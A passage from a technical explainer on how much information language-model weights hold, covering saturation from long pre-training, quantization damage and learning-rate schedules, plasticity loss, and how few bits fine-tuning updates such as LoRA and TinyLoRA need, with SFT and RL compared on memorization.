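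The 28.8 billion bits are a more realistic limit than the file's 128 billion bits for estimating how much room a model has for new computation. They are not a proven maximum, since a better training method might let the model store more. The room left also depends on how much of the 28.8 billion bits is already in use, which is a separate question for a model trained on trillions of tokens.

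## Does training on very large amounts of data exhaust a model's capacity?

Developers train small language models on far more text than the weights can hold. If every batch of text kept filling the weights, a model with 8 billion parameters would use up its 28.8 billion bits of storage capacity early in training, and anything it learned afterwards would have to replace something else. Rounding or fine-tuning a model's weights does do more damage as a long training run goes on, but researchers disagree about whether this happens because the weights are filling up.

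### Tokens per parameter

With a fixed amount of computation, a developer can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so doubling the parameters halves the number of tokens. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that the loss is lowest at about 20 tokens per parameter. This compute-optimal ratio doesn't account for the cost of running the model after training. Small models are cheaper to run, so developers often train them on many more tokens per parameter than this.

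The table shows how far some models exceed it. The Llama figures come from *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025). The figures for the open models Apertus and SmolLM3 come from *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025).

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
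|---|---|---|---|
| Compute-optimal example | 8 billion | 160 billion | 20 |
| Llama-2-7B | 7 billion | 1.8 trillion | 260 |
| Llama-3-8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,900 |
| Apertus 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,900 |
| SmolLM3 | 3 billion | 11 trillion | 3,700 |

The model's 28.8 billion bits of storage come to about 0.002 bits for each of the 15 trillion training tokens. Good models need around 2 bits to encode a token of new text, so the training text contains roughly a thousand times as much information as the weights can store.

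Training on more information than a model can store doesn't show that the model is full. Even the compute-optimal example trains on about ten times as much information as it could store, yet the codes that Qiu and colleagues calculated for compute-optimal models take only about 1 bit per parameter. The capacity in use depends on how much the model retains from training. General rules can take up little room however many examples of them the text contains. A model stores a fact reliably only after training on it many times, so it may retain almost nothing of a detail that appears once, even if it has room.

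### Quantization error as a sign of fullness

If long training packs more information into the weights, rounding them should do more damage. Two groups found this pattern in 2024. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained models with 30 to 220 million parameters on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens, then quantized the finished models. The rise in loss followed the formula

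δ = C · (D^0.51 / N^0.34) · e^(−P/0.59)

Here δ is the rise in loss, D is the number of training tokens, N is the number of parameters, P is the number of bits per weight after quantization, and C is a constant. δ increases with more training data and decreases with more parameters or more bits per weight.

Ouyang and colleagues (2024), in *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs*, fitted a similar formula to Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, using checkpoints from the first 206 billion tokens of training. Their formula uses a power of P instead of an exponential, but the two agree fairly well over the range people use in practice.

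| Change | Effect on δ, Kumar and colleagues | Effect on δ, Ouyang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the training tokens | × 3.2 | × 3.4 |
| Ten times the parameters | × 0.45 | × 0.59 |
| 3 bits per weight instead of 4 | × 5.4 | × 4.9 |

According to Ouyang and colleagues, 4-bit quantization would raise the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model by 0.2 nats after 4.5 trillion training tokens and by 0.4 nats after 13 trillion. For a 405-billion-parameter model, the increase would reach 0.2 nats after 48 trillion tokens. Kumar and colleagues point out that beyond some amount of data, further training makes the quantized model worse, because the damage from rounding grows faster than the original model improves. Reaching that point would take an unrealistic amount of data at 8 bits per weight, but at 5 bits or fewer it becomes a concern for models trained on well over 1,000 tokens per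 parameter.

Kumar and colleagues suggest, as an intuition, that models compress more information into their weights as they train on more data. Ouyang and colleagues propose quantization damage as a measure of how fully trained a model is. In their view, a model that loses nothing when quantized to a few bits has not yet used the precision of its weights. The idea is now common enough that some researchers assume it. *The Fine-Tuning Trap* (2026), for example, attributes the trouble with fine-tuning models below a billion parameters to their being "densely packed" with pre-trained knowledge.

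The formulas fit this idea imperfectly. If the damage showed how full a model is, and fullness depended on tokens per parameter, then increasing tokens and parameters by the same factor would not change the damage. But increasing both tenfold multiplies the damage by about 1.5 in one formula and 2 in the other.

Kumar and colleagues also showed that the amount of information in the weights isn't the only thing that matters. Models they trained with rounded weights throughout lost less performance when quantized further, apparently because training had found weights that tolerate rounding. According to their fit, a model trained with 8-bit weights does as well as a 16-bit model with over 90 percent as many parameters, so most of the benefit of precision comes from the first 8 bits.

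### The learning-rate explanation

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. Developers usually raise it briefly at the start of training and lower it later. In many runs, they lower it gradually along a cosine curve. In others, they keep it constant for most of the run and lower it quickly at the end, which lets researchers separate the effect of the learning rate from that of the data.

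Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues quantized hundreds of checkpoints from open training runs of models with up to 32 billion parameters, trained on up to 15 trillion tokens. SmolLM3 kept a constant learning rate for about 10 trillion tokens. Its quantization error rose early, stayed roughly level, and then rose sharply when the learning rate began to fall. By that point SmolLM3 had seen over 3,000 tokens per parameter, several times the highest ratio that Kumar and colleagues tested. The OLMo 2 models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, lowered the learning rate slowly for 4 to 6 trillion tokens and then steeply in a short final phase. Their quantization error rose slowly at first and steeply in the final phase.

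In a controlled experiment, Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues trained a model with 160 million parameters at a constant learning rate. At several points between about 10 and 100 billion tokens, they copied the model and finished training the copy with a falling learning rate. The finished copies had similar quantization errors, although the formula of Kumar and colleagues predicts that the error triples over this range. When Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues used a cosine schedule, as the earlier study had, the error rose with more data. With a constant rate followed by a quick decay, it rose more slowly in a model with 70 million parameters and not at all in the one with 160 million.

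Several other results are hard to explain by the amount of stored information:

- Of two models trained on the same data to about the same loss, the one with the higher learning rate had the smaller quantization error.
- Averaging the weights of several checkpoints from a constant-rate run gave a 3-bit model at least as good as those made by lowering the learning rate, although the averaged model was worse before quantization.
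- SmolLM3's quantization error fell when its developers trained it on longer texts, rose when they trained it on reasoning, and fell again during fine-tuning. A model that was simply filling up should not become easier to quantize with more training.

### Why a lower learning rate makes weights more fragile

Suppose the loss along some direction is ht²/2, where t is the distance from the minimum and h is the curvature. The gradient is ht, so with a learning rate η, one step changes t to (1 − ηh)t. If h is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last, and the weights leave the valley. The curvature can therefore be at most 200 with a learning rate of 0.01, and at most 2,000 with a learning rate of 0.001. In a valley ten times as sharp, the same rounding error raises the loss ten times as much.

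This calculation is for plain gradient descent. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, note that nobody has conclusively shown that language models, which are trained with more complicated methods, behave the same way. Measurements by Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues fit the explanation, though. In the model with 160 million parameters, the sum of the curvatures stayed level while the learning rate was constant and rose abruptly when the rate fell, much like the quantization error. They also found that rounding moved the weights further in models trained with high learning rates but raised the loss less, because the valley around those weights was flatter.

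Ouyang and colleagues observed that weights change a lot early in training and very little later, and took this as a sign that the model had begun to rely on the finer digits of its weights. But a falling learning rate also makes weights change less. Their checkpoints come from within single training runs, so the later ones were trained on more data and saved at a lower learning rate.

### What remains of the saturation reading

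The jump in quantization error at the end of training may still mean that more of each weight comes into use. The loss falls as the learning rate falls, and weights in a sharper minimum take more digits to specify. But the jump happens during a short final phase, after trillions of tokens have barely changed the quantization error, so those digits seem to come into use more because of smaller steps than because of additional data.

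A flat quantization error also doesn't prove that the weights have stopped storing new information. If the learning rate limits how sharp the loss minimum can become, the error can stay level while the model keeps learning. Quantization error is therefore a poor measure of how much of a model's capacity is in use, whether or not the error rises. The same problem may affect estimates of the local learning coefficient (LLC), which rise during training too and are hard to separate from curvature.

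The amount of training data still has some effect in very small models. The 70-million-parameter model's error still grew with more tokens, and the 160-million-parameter model's error rose slightly even at a constant learning rate. Kumar and colleagues replaced their cosine learning-rate schedule with a linear one for a 30-million-parameter model and still saw more damage with more data.

Springer and colleagues trained models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens each, with a learning rate that fell to zero, and then added random noise of a fixed size to the finished weights. The more tokens a model had seen, the more the noise worsened its performance. For a model with 30 million parameters, these runs cover roughly 130 to 4,300 tokens per parameter. However, a longer cosine schedule also spends more steps at low learning rates, so the experiment doesn't fully separate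 the effect of those steps from the effect of training on more tokens. Separating them in larger models would require stopping a constant-rate run at several points spread over trillions of tokens, lowering the learning rate in the same way each time, and comparing the results.

### Fine-tuning after long pre-training

A full model might also be harder to fine-tune, since new learning would have to displace old knowledge. Springer and colleagues tested this on OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters. They fine-tuned checkpoints from different points in its pre-training to follow instructions, choosing the best learning rate for each. The checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion before fine-tuning but worse afterward, by up to 3 percent on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, and by about 2 percent on ARC, a set of school science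 questions. After fine-tuning, it performed about as well as a model pre-trained on half as many tokens.

They saw no such effect in a model with 7 billion parameters trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with 3,000 for the smaller model, so the difference in results is compatible with a limit that depends on model size. The effect also varied with the task. When they trained OLMo-1B to answer questions about images, more pre-training did not hurt its performance on that task but did increase the damage this training caused to some of its other abilities.

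Springer and colleagues explain the growing sensitivity with a simple model that doesn't need to run out of capacity. A two-layer linear network learns a set of patterns one after another, from the strongest to the weakest. Learning a pattern of strength σ lowers the loss by σ². If we then add noise with variance γ² to every weight of a network of width d, the newly learned pattern also adds 2dγ²σ to the damage. The net change in the loss after adding noise is

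(2dγ² − σ)σ

For a network of width 100 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, 2dγ² is 0.5. Learning a pattern of strength 2 lowers the loss by 3, even with the noise. Learning a pattern of strength 0.1 raises the loss by 0.04, because the gain is smaller than the extra damage from the noise. Learning more patterns makes the network more fragile, even though it has enough parameters for all of them from the start.

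Rofin and colleagues tested the capacity explanation more directly. If a model had to give up old abilities to make room for new data, two copies that fit the new data equally well should lose about the same amount of ability. The researchers fine-tuned four models of a billion parameters each at several learning rates and compared them at the same fine-tuning loss. Copies trained with higher learning rates lost more of their general abilities, and their internal representations moved further from those of the original model. All the copies lost some ability, so the result doesn't rule out some competition for capacity, but much of the loss could be avoided without changing the model's size or the data.

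They then fine-tuned SmolLM3 from different points in its pre-training. The amount it forgot stayed about the same while the pre-training learning rate was constant, and surged when the rate fell. Sharpness, which they estimated by adding noise to the weights, followed the same pattern in SmolLM3 and in Apertus 8B. They conclude that the falling learning rate, more than the number of tokens, causes these increases. They acknowledge that their evidence is correlational, and most of it comes from models with 1 to 3 billion parameters.

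### Losing plasticity at a constant learning rate

Forgetting old abilities is different from failing to learn new ones. Rofin and colleagues describe the sharper models as quick both to learn and to forget. Another 2026 study found that plasticity, the ability to keep learning, declines even when the learning rate never falls.

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained transformers on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, they trained a temporary copy of the model on a ninth language, Vietnamese, and measured how quickly its loss fell. The models had between 5 and 314 million parameters, not counting the table of token vectors.

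At first, most models learned Vietnamese faster after more cycles, because knowing other languages helped. Eventually every model began to learn it more slowly. The smallest got worse straight after the first cycle, while a model with 83 million parameters did so only after the seventh. The changes were small. The largest model's average loss while learning Vietnamese improved by a little over 1.5 percent before the trend reversed. The researchers fitted the turning point as

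T = 0.000013 · P^0.83

where P is the number of parameters and T is the number of blocks of 5 billion tokens. Doubling the size of a model therefore delays the turning point by a factor of about 1.8. For a billion parameters, the formula gives 1.8 trillion tokens. This is near the point where OLMo-1B became harder to fine-tune, but the falling learning rate may explain that result, so the agreement could be a coincidence. For 8 billion parameters, the formula gives about 10 trillion tokens, fewer than the 15 trillion used for Llama-3-8B. That is an extrapolation to a model 25 times larger than any in the study.

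Switching abruptly between languages could itself cause the decline, so Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also trained their models with 5, 12 and 27 million parameters on all eight languages mixed together. These models eventually lost plasticity too. After 475 billion tokens, or about 17,600 for each parameter outside the token table, the 27-million-parameter model learned more slowly than at its first test. When the languages alternated, this happened after 320 billion tokens.

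Parts of these models did hardly anything while the models were learning more slowly, which doesn't look like a network running out of room. In the model with 53 million parameters, over 95 percent of the MLP units in one layer became dormant, meaning that their average activity was at most 1 percent of the layer's mean. In the model with 106 million parameters, nearly 80 percent of the units in one layer became dormant. Some attention heads spread their attention almost evenly over the text, so they did little more than average over it. As with the dead units in Norton's Atari agents, though, training may not easily bring dormant units back into use.

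Dormant units don't fully explain the decline either. In the model with 12 million parameters, their share did not grow after the fifth cycle, but the model kept losing plasticity. Other indicators are similarly weak. *Local Redundancy* compared five in an image classifier that learned 3,000 tasks in sequence. The best one estimates how much information about random labels a single small training step could store. Its correlation with accuracy on the next ten tasks was only 0.09 after controlling for the number of earlier tasks.

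### Weight decay and later learning

Changing weight decay, the penalty on large weights, can help restore a model's plasticity without making the model larger or training it on less data. This suggests that training on a lot of data doesn't simply fill the weights. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pre-trained Llama-2 and OLMo-2 models of up to 4 billion parameters with different amounts of weight decay, then fine-tuned them on twelve tasks. Models trained with more than the usual weight decay of 0.1 generally learned the tasks better. On the reasoning tasks, 1.0 worked best for models pre-trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and 0.3 worked best for those pre-trained on 140.

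A model that is slightly worse after pre-training can still do better after fine-tuning. At 140 tokens per parameter, OLMo-2-1B reached a loss of 2.609 with weight decay at 0.1 and 2.621 with weight decay at 0.3, but the model with the higher weight decay did noticeably better after fine-tuning on the reasoning tasks. A difference of 0.012 nats would be negligible under most tolerances for calling capacity unused, so two models that count as equally good at the original task can differ in how well they learn the next one.

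The result doesn't show whether capacity is the cause. Models with more weight decay had a smaller gap between their losses on training text and new text, which suggests that they had memorized less of the training text. Weight decay might therefore help by leaving more capacity for later learning. But at a setting of 1.0, the matrices that determine which tokens attention heads attend to also had about half the usual rank, and simple classifiers could more easily identify the topic or sentiment of a text from the model's hidden activations. Han and colleagues consider all of these possible explanations but did not test which one improves later learning.

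### A bottleneck in the output layer

The clearest case of a model reaching a limit during long training involves only one part of the network. *Why do small language models underperform?* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) reports that in Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters, trained on 300 billion tokens, the loss began to rise late in training, even on the kind of text they were training on. The final Pythia-160M answered 73.4 percent of a set of science questions correctly, compared with 79.6 percent for its best earlier checkpoint.

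The cause seems to be the output layer. A language model multiplies its final vector of d numbers by a V-by-d matrix to get a score for each of the V tokens in its vocabulary. Pythia-160M has about 50,000 tokens but only 768 dimensions, so its lists of scores can vary in at most 768 independent ways, whatever the earlier layers compute. During training, the singular values of this matrix became more and more even, as if the model were using every available direction. Then a few suddenly grew much larger than the rest, at about the time the loss began to rise.

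Godey and colleagues tested the effect of the output layer's width by itself. They froze several larger models and trained new output layers of limited rank on them. Predictions became noticeably worse when the rank was below about 1,000, whatever the size of the model. A large network with plenty of capacity elsewhere would therefore perform badly if its output layer were too narrow, and its rising loss could easily be mistaken for a sign that the whole network was full.

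The same limit is unlikely to explain much in models with billions of parameters. Using simple statistics of five-token sequences, the researchers estimated that the error in approximating an ideal output layer becomes negligible only at 10,000 to 15,000 dimensions. Llama-3-8B, for example, has 4,096. But in their experiments the loss grew slowly with this error, so an output layer can fall well short of the ideal and raise the loss only slightly.

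## How much information does fine-tuning add to the weights?

If two people have the same pre-trained model, one can share a fine-tuned version with the other by sending only the change to its weights. The length of that message is an upper limit on the information that fine-tuning added. It can be as short as 26 bytes for a model with billions of parameters. But the update relies on what the base model already contains, so its size is a poor measure of how much of the network the new behavior uses.

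### Training in a random subspace

A network with D parameters has D directions in which training can move its weights. In 2018, Chunyuan Li and colleagues asked how many of them training needs. They wrote the weights as

θ = θ₀ + Pz

where θ₀ is the starting point, P is a fixed random matrix with D rows and d columns, and z is a list of d numbers that starts at zero. Training changes only z. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest d that reaches a chosen level of performance, usually 90 percent of what ordinary training reaches. A network with 199,210 parameters that classified handwritten digits had an intrinsic dimension of about 750.

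Geometry explains why a random choice of directions can work. If a network has three parameters and the good settings form a plane, a random line through the starting point almost always hits that plane, so one direction is enough. If the good settings form only a line, training needs two random directions, because a single one would almost always miss. In general, if the good settings of D parameters form a flat surface of s dimensions, training needs D − s random directions to reach it. The intrinsic dimension is therefore another count of the constraints the task puts on the weights. Curvature counts measure these constraints close to the solution, while the intrinsic dimension depends on whether training can get there from the starting point.

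Armen Aghajanyan and colleagues applied the method to fine-tuning in 2020. They started from the pre-trained language model RoBERTa and trained it to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. With 200 trainable numbers, it reached 90 percent of the performance of full fine-tuning. However, answering "yes" every time is already right for about two thirds of the pairs. If full fine-tuning gets 90 percent right, 90 percent of that performance is 81 percent, which is only about 60 percent of the improvement that full fine-tuning makes over always answering "yes". Still, storing the 200 numbers at 32 bits each takes only 6,400 bits, plus a seed to regenerate P.

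*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (Donoway et al., 2025) reports similar results for newer models. The researchers trained only a random selection of individual parameters. Training 10 to 100 of them recovered up to half of the performance gap between the pre-trained model and full fine-tuning, and recovering 95 percent took thousands to tens of thousands. Across tasks, model sizes and model families, the share of the gap recovered followed a logistic curve as the number of trained parameters grew, rising slowly, then steeply, then slowly again. These counts are upper limits on how many parameters a task needs, since fewer might be enough if they were chosen better.

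### LoRA and smaller adapters

Engineers rarely use random subspaces in practice. The most common way to fine-tune with few parameters is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes a weight matrix W and adds a trainable low-rank update:

W′ = W + (a/r)BA

LoRA adds aBA to a weight matrix W, where B has r columns, A has r rows, and a is a fixed scale. B starts at zero, so training starts from the base model. If W has d_in inputs and d_out outputs, A and B together have r(d_in + d_out) parameters. LoRA learns its directions during training, unlike random-subspace methods, which fix them beforehand.

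LoRA-XS, a smaller variant, keeps the r strongest singular directions of W fixed and trains only the r-by-r matrix that recombines them. The table gives the number of trainable parameters for one 4,096 by 4,096 matrix.

| Method | Trainable parameters |
|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 16,777,216 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 65,536 |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 8,192 |
| LoRA-XS, rank 8 | 64 |
| LoRA-XS, rank 1 | 1 |

A model has hundreds of such matrices. For Llama-3-8B, even rank-1 LoRA trains about 3 million parameters, according to Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They introduced TinyLoRA, the method with which Zhu and colleagues later calculated generalization bounds. TinyLoRA replaces the trainable matrix of LoRA-XS with a weighted sum of fixed random matrices:

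W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V hold the strongest singular directions of W and their singular values, and P₁ to P_u are the random matrices. Training changes only the weights v₁ to v_u. Many weight matrices can share the same v, so a whole model can have as few as one trainable parameter.

### Thirteen parameters

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of 7,500 math word problems, in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to predict the tokens of a worked solution. In reinforcement learning (RL), it writes its own solutions and a program checks the final answers. They used an RL method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares several answers to the same problem. If one of four answers is right, GRPO makes that answer more likely and the other three less likely. If all four are right or all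 four are wrong, the model learns nothing from them.

With 13 trainable parameters of 16 bits each, or 208 bits in total, the model solved 91 percent of test problems after RL and 83 percent after SFT. With 120 parameters, it solved 95 percent after RL and 84 percent after SFT.

The paper gives two baseline scores for the model, so the gain from the 13 parameters is unclear. The text gives 76 percent before training, which makes the gain 15 points, but a table lists 88.2 percent for this model and 76.0 percent for the 3-billion-parameter version. If 88.2 is right, RL with 13 parameters added about 3 points, and SFT made the model worse. The two scores might come from different prompts or grading, but a later measurement supports the higher one. In *How Low Can You Go*, Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) found that the model already solves about 91 percent before fine-tuning.

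GSM8K is therefore too easy for this model to show much improvement. On average over six sets of math problems, most of them harder, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues report 40.3 percent before fine-tuning, 50.1 with 13 parameters, 53.2 with 196, and 55.2 with full fine-tuning. By these figures, 13 parameters recover about two thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning. But the figures for the original and fully fine-tuned models come from another paper, so differences in testing could account for part of the apparent gain from 13 parameters. On MATH-500, one of the six sets, they list 64.6 percent before fine-tuning and 74.6 percent with 13 parameters, while Kulkarni and colleagues measured 72 to 75 percent for the same model before fine-tuning.

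### The October 2026 replication

Kulkarni and colleagues trained ten models with TinyLoRA in October 2026, mainly to compare GRPO with a different search method. They changed parts of the original experiment, such as training the larger models on harder problems than those in GSM8K. With 16 parameters, GRPO improved Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by only 0.1 points on both GSM8K and MATH-500.

It helped much more with Qwen2.5-7B, the version without instruction training, but the gain depended on the decoding method. The table compares sampling, which picks each token at random according to its probability, with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token.

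| Trainable parameters | GSM8K, sampled | GSM8K, greedy | MATH-500, sampled | MATH-500, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.9% | 88.0% | 43.5% | 64.0% |
| 4 | 71.8% | 86.7% | 50.4% | 64.8% |
| 16 | 77.6% | 88.5% | 57.8% | 67.7% |
| 256 | 80.5% | 88.2% | 60.4% | 67.1% |

With 256 trained parameters, the model's sampled answers were still worse than the untrained model's greedy answers. The small update may have worked largely by making the model choose likely tokens more often. Switching to greedy decoding has the same effect, and it raises the MATH-500 score by about 20 points without changing any weights.

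Other model families gained less than Qwen. With four trained parameters or fewer, GRPO improved the Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek base models by at most 1.9 points. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues found that Llama needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen for the same performance, and they mention that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pre-training. Within the Qwen family, larger models needed fewer trained parameters to get close to their best performance. This fits their suggestion that the model already has the knowledge it needs and only has to change its style, for example by writing longer solutions.

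### Compressing an adapter after training

Another way to limit the size of an update is to train an ordinary adapter and then compress it. In *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026) looked for the smallest file that keeps 90 percent of the improvement in loss on new examples. For instance, if fine-tuning lowers the loss from 1.0 to 0.6, the compressed adapter must reach 0.64 or less.

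The size of that file depended on the base model as well as the data. When David and colleagues fine-tuned seven models on the same three datasets, the dataset that needed the most bits was not the same for every model. This makes sense if an update only has to supply what the base model lacks.

Compression can even improve a badly trained adapter. David and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on math problems with correct final answers but worked solutions taken from other problems. The model's GSM8K accuracy fell from 77.6 to 23.7 percent, then rose to 82.9 percent after they heavily compressed the adapter. This is partly because the update pointed in a useful direction but went too far. For example, if applying a fraction α of an update changes performance by α − 2.5α², the full update lowers performance by 1.5, while a fifth of it raises performance by 0.1. In the experiment, a coarser description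 of the update gave a better model, so we cannot assume that each extra bit is useful.

### Excess description length

The methods so far limit the size of the update. Donoway and colleagues instead measure how much useful information training took from the data. Their measure, the excess description length (EDL), builds on the prequential code:

EDL = Σ ℓᵢ − n·L_test

where ℓᵢ is the cost of label i just before the model trains on it, n is the number of labels, and L_test is the trained model's average loss on new examples. Suppose four labels cost 4, 3, 2.5 and 2.2 bits, for a total of 11.7, and the final test loss is 2 bits. Four new labels would cost 8 bits, so the EDL is 3.7 bits.

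If the labels are random, nothing the model learns helps it predict new ones. Encoding a new label takes 2 bits both before and after training, so the EDL is zero even if the model memorizes the whole training set. Measurements of storage capacity, by contrast, count every bit of random data the model memorizes. Rare abilities also add little to the EDL, because they hardly change the average loss.

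Donoway and colleagues want to use the EDL to tell whether fine-tuning elicited an ability the model already had or taught it a new one. If the model already has the ability, training only needs to select which of its existing skills to use, and a few examples may be enough. For example, choosing one of eight skills takes 3 bits. In that case the first examples are the most informative, so the EDL per example falls as the dataset grows.

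A new ability may have many parts, and the model may not generalize until it has seen all of them. If there are ten parts and each example shows one at random, seeing every part takes about 29 examples on average. The EDL per example can therefore rise at first. Models also learn the format of the answers early, which can look like rapid learning of the task, so Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the tokens that contain the answer.

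They report that adapters begin to do worse than full fine-tuning when the EDL exceeds about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trainable parameter for elicited abilities, and about 1 bit for taught ones. In one test, first teaching a model multiplication in a different notation reduced the information it needed for the later task by a factor of 10 to 100, as one would expect if the later training was now eliciting an ability instead of teaching it.

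The theory doesn't explain these thresholds, and the EDL also depends on the training method, including the learning rate. The EDL measures how much the model had to learn from the data, so a low value can mean either that the model already had the ability, however complicated, or that the ability is new but simple. A rule such as "answer in capital letters" may be new to a model and still take few bits to learn.

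### How much an adapter can hold

An adapter can hold far more information than most fine-tuning seems to need. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* applies the random-token method, previously used on whole models, to adapters on frozen models. The main experiments used a 2.2-million-parameter transformer and 256,000 training steps.

| What training could change | Trainable parameters | Bits stored per parameter |
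|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 2.2 million | 3.95 |
| LoRA on all matrices, rank 16 | 197,000 | 3.40 |
| LoRA on MLP matrices, rank 5 | 38,000 | 3.06 |
| LoRA on all matrices, rank 3 | 37,000 | 2.99 |
| LoRA on all matrices, rank 1 | 12,000 | 2.39 |
| LoRA on attention matrices, rank 8 | 37,000 | 2.03 |

An adapter on the MLP matrices stored 1.5 times as much information as one of the same size on the attention matrices. In Qwen2.5-0.5B it stored more than four times as much, though the attention adapters there were sensitive to the learning rate. This may be because an MLP adapter changes the vector at the current position directly, while an attention adapter acts only through averages over earlier positions.

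The researchers also put a rank-16 adapter on a model with random, untrained weights. At first it stored only 0.71 bits per parameter, compared with 2.80 on the pre-trained model. The gap came from the scale of the random model's output, not from its lack of the patterns that pre-training creates. The random model's token scores were so small that no change to its hidden vectors could give any token a probability above about 2 percent. When the researchers added one trainable number that multiplied all the scores, the adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter on the random model and 2.96 on the pre-trained one.

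Pre-training therefore gives an adapter no advantage in storing random data. It may even be a slight disadvantage, because a pre-trained model is fitted to ordinary text. Such a model initially uses well over 1,000 bits to encode a random sequence that contains 704 bits of information, and training has to remove this excess before any of the sequence counts as stored.

These figures are lower bounds because the amount of stored information was still rising slowly when training ended. They show how much information training can store in an adapter, but not how much it can store without making the model worse at predicting ordinary text.

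### What supervised and reinforcement learning store

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues suggest that RL works with smaller updates because the model has less information to absorb. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit. Their GSM8K training sampled 90,000 answers, so the rewards carried at most 90,000 bits. SFT trains the model to predict every token of every worked solution, including details of wording that don't affect the answer. If a solution has 150 tokens and the model's loss is half a bit per token, the 7,500 solutions contain about 560,000 bits.

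*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* tests this idea by training the same kind of adapter, with 2.2 million parameters, on three-digit addition. The base model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, got 77 percent of the sums right, and both SFT and GRPO raised this to about 94 percent. The researchers then compared how well each adapter encoded the answers it had trained on with how well it encoded answers to new sums. After they subtracted the result for adapters trained on other sums, the SFT adapter had stored about 193 bits specific to its 2,000 training examples and the GRPO adapter about 57. At 2 bits per parameter, each adapter could have held over 4 million bits.

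They also hid secret codes in a second task, which asked the model to copy a field from a record in the prompt. A few training questions asked for codes that did not appear in the prompt, so the model could answer them only from memory. SFT stored 92 percent of the information in the two-digit codes and 60 percent of that in the eight-digit ones. An eight-digit code contains 26.4 bits, and SFT stored 4.5 of them when the code appeared once in the training set and 23.8 when it appeared 16 times.

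GRPO stored none of the secrets, because it can reward an answer only if the model produces it. For each two-digit code that appeared 64 times in the training set, the model produced 1,536 answers, of which at most 10 were right. It never produced the eight-digit codes. The addition task shows that GRPO can store answers the model already gives often, so the failure to store secrets shows only that RL has trouble storing answers the model would almost never give.

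### Are full fine-tuning updates low-rank or sparse?

LoRA forces an update to be low-rank, but full fine-tuning can change every weight independently. Whether its updates are low-rank depends on how rank is measured. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) counts the singular values above 1 percent of the largest. By this measure, an update from supervised fine-tuning had 97 percent of full rank, but the difference between two random initializations of the same model, which is pure noise, had 99.6 percent. A high count may therefore come from small random changes across the whole matrix, which can hide a few larger changes that matter.

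RL fine-tuning often leaves most weights exactly as they were. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) found that about 80 to 86 percent of the weights did not change. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the update matrices still had nearly full rank, so the changes were not confined to a few directions.

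Rounding explains part of this sparsity. Near 0.02, neighboring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart, so a stored weight changes only once training has moved it by about 0.00006. With a learning rate of 0.000003, that takes about 20 steps in the same direction. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) identifies the low learning rate as the main cause. RL uses a low rate because it becomes unstable at the higher rates common in SFT.

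*The Path Not Taken* (2025) argues that RL already tends to change some weights more than others, and that rounding only makes this tendency easier to see. In its experiments, RL changed the weights most involved in a matrix's strongest singular directions less often than chance would predict. The sparsity of the updates also depends on the training data. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, SFT also gave sparse updates when its examples resembled what the model would already write, and training on preferences between answers gave dense updates when the answers were unlike the model's own writing.

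*Sparsity Curse* (2026) finds that RL mostly changes the middle layers, while SFT also changes the output layer a good deal. *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes earlier work that found that SFT updates for different tasks lie along similar directions, whereas RL updates are nearly perpendicular to one another.

### Low rank, sparsity and information

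None of these properties shows how much information an update contains. The rank-1 adapter on Qwen2.5-0.5B had about 550,000 parameters and stored about 1.2 million bits of random data, or 2.22 bits per parameter. A TinyLoRA update with 13 parameters can have rank 2 in every matrix it changes, but it contains at most 208 bits. Multiplying a full-rank weight matrix by 1.01 is a full-rank update, but one number describes it.

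Sparse updates can also take many bits to describe. If RL changes a fifth of the weights in a model with 7 billion parameters, and the changed weights follow no pattern, listing their positions alone takes about 5 billion bits. TinyLoRA, by contrast, can change nearly every weight in the matrices it adapts. The list of positions is only an upper limit on the information in a sparse update, because many changes may have no useful effect, and different ones might work just as well.

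### Why a tiny update can unlock a large ability

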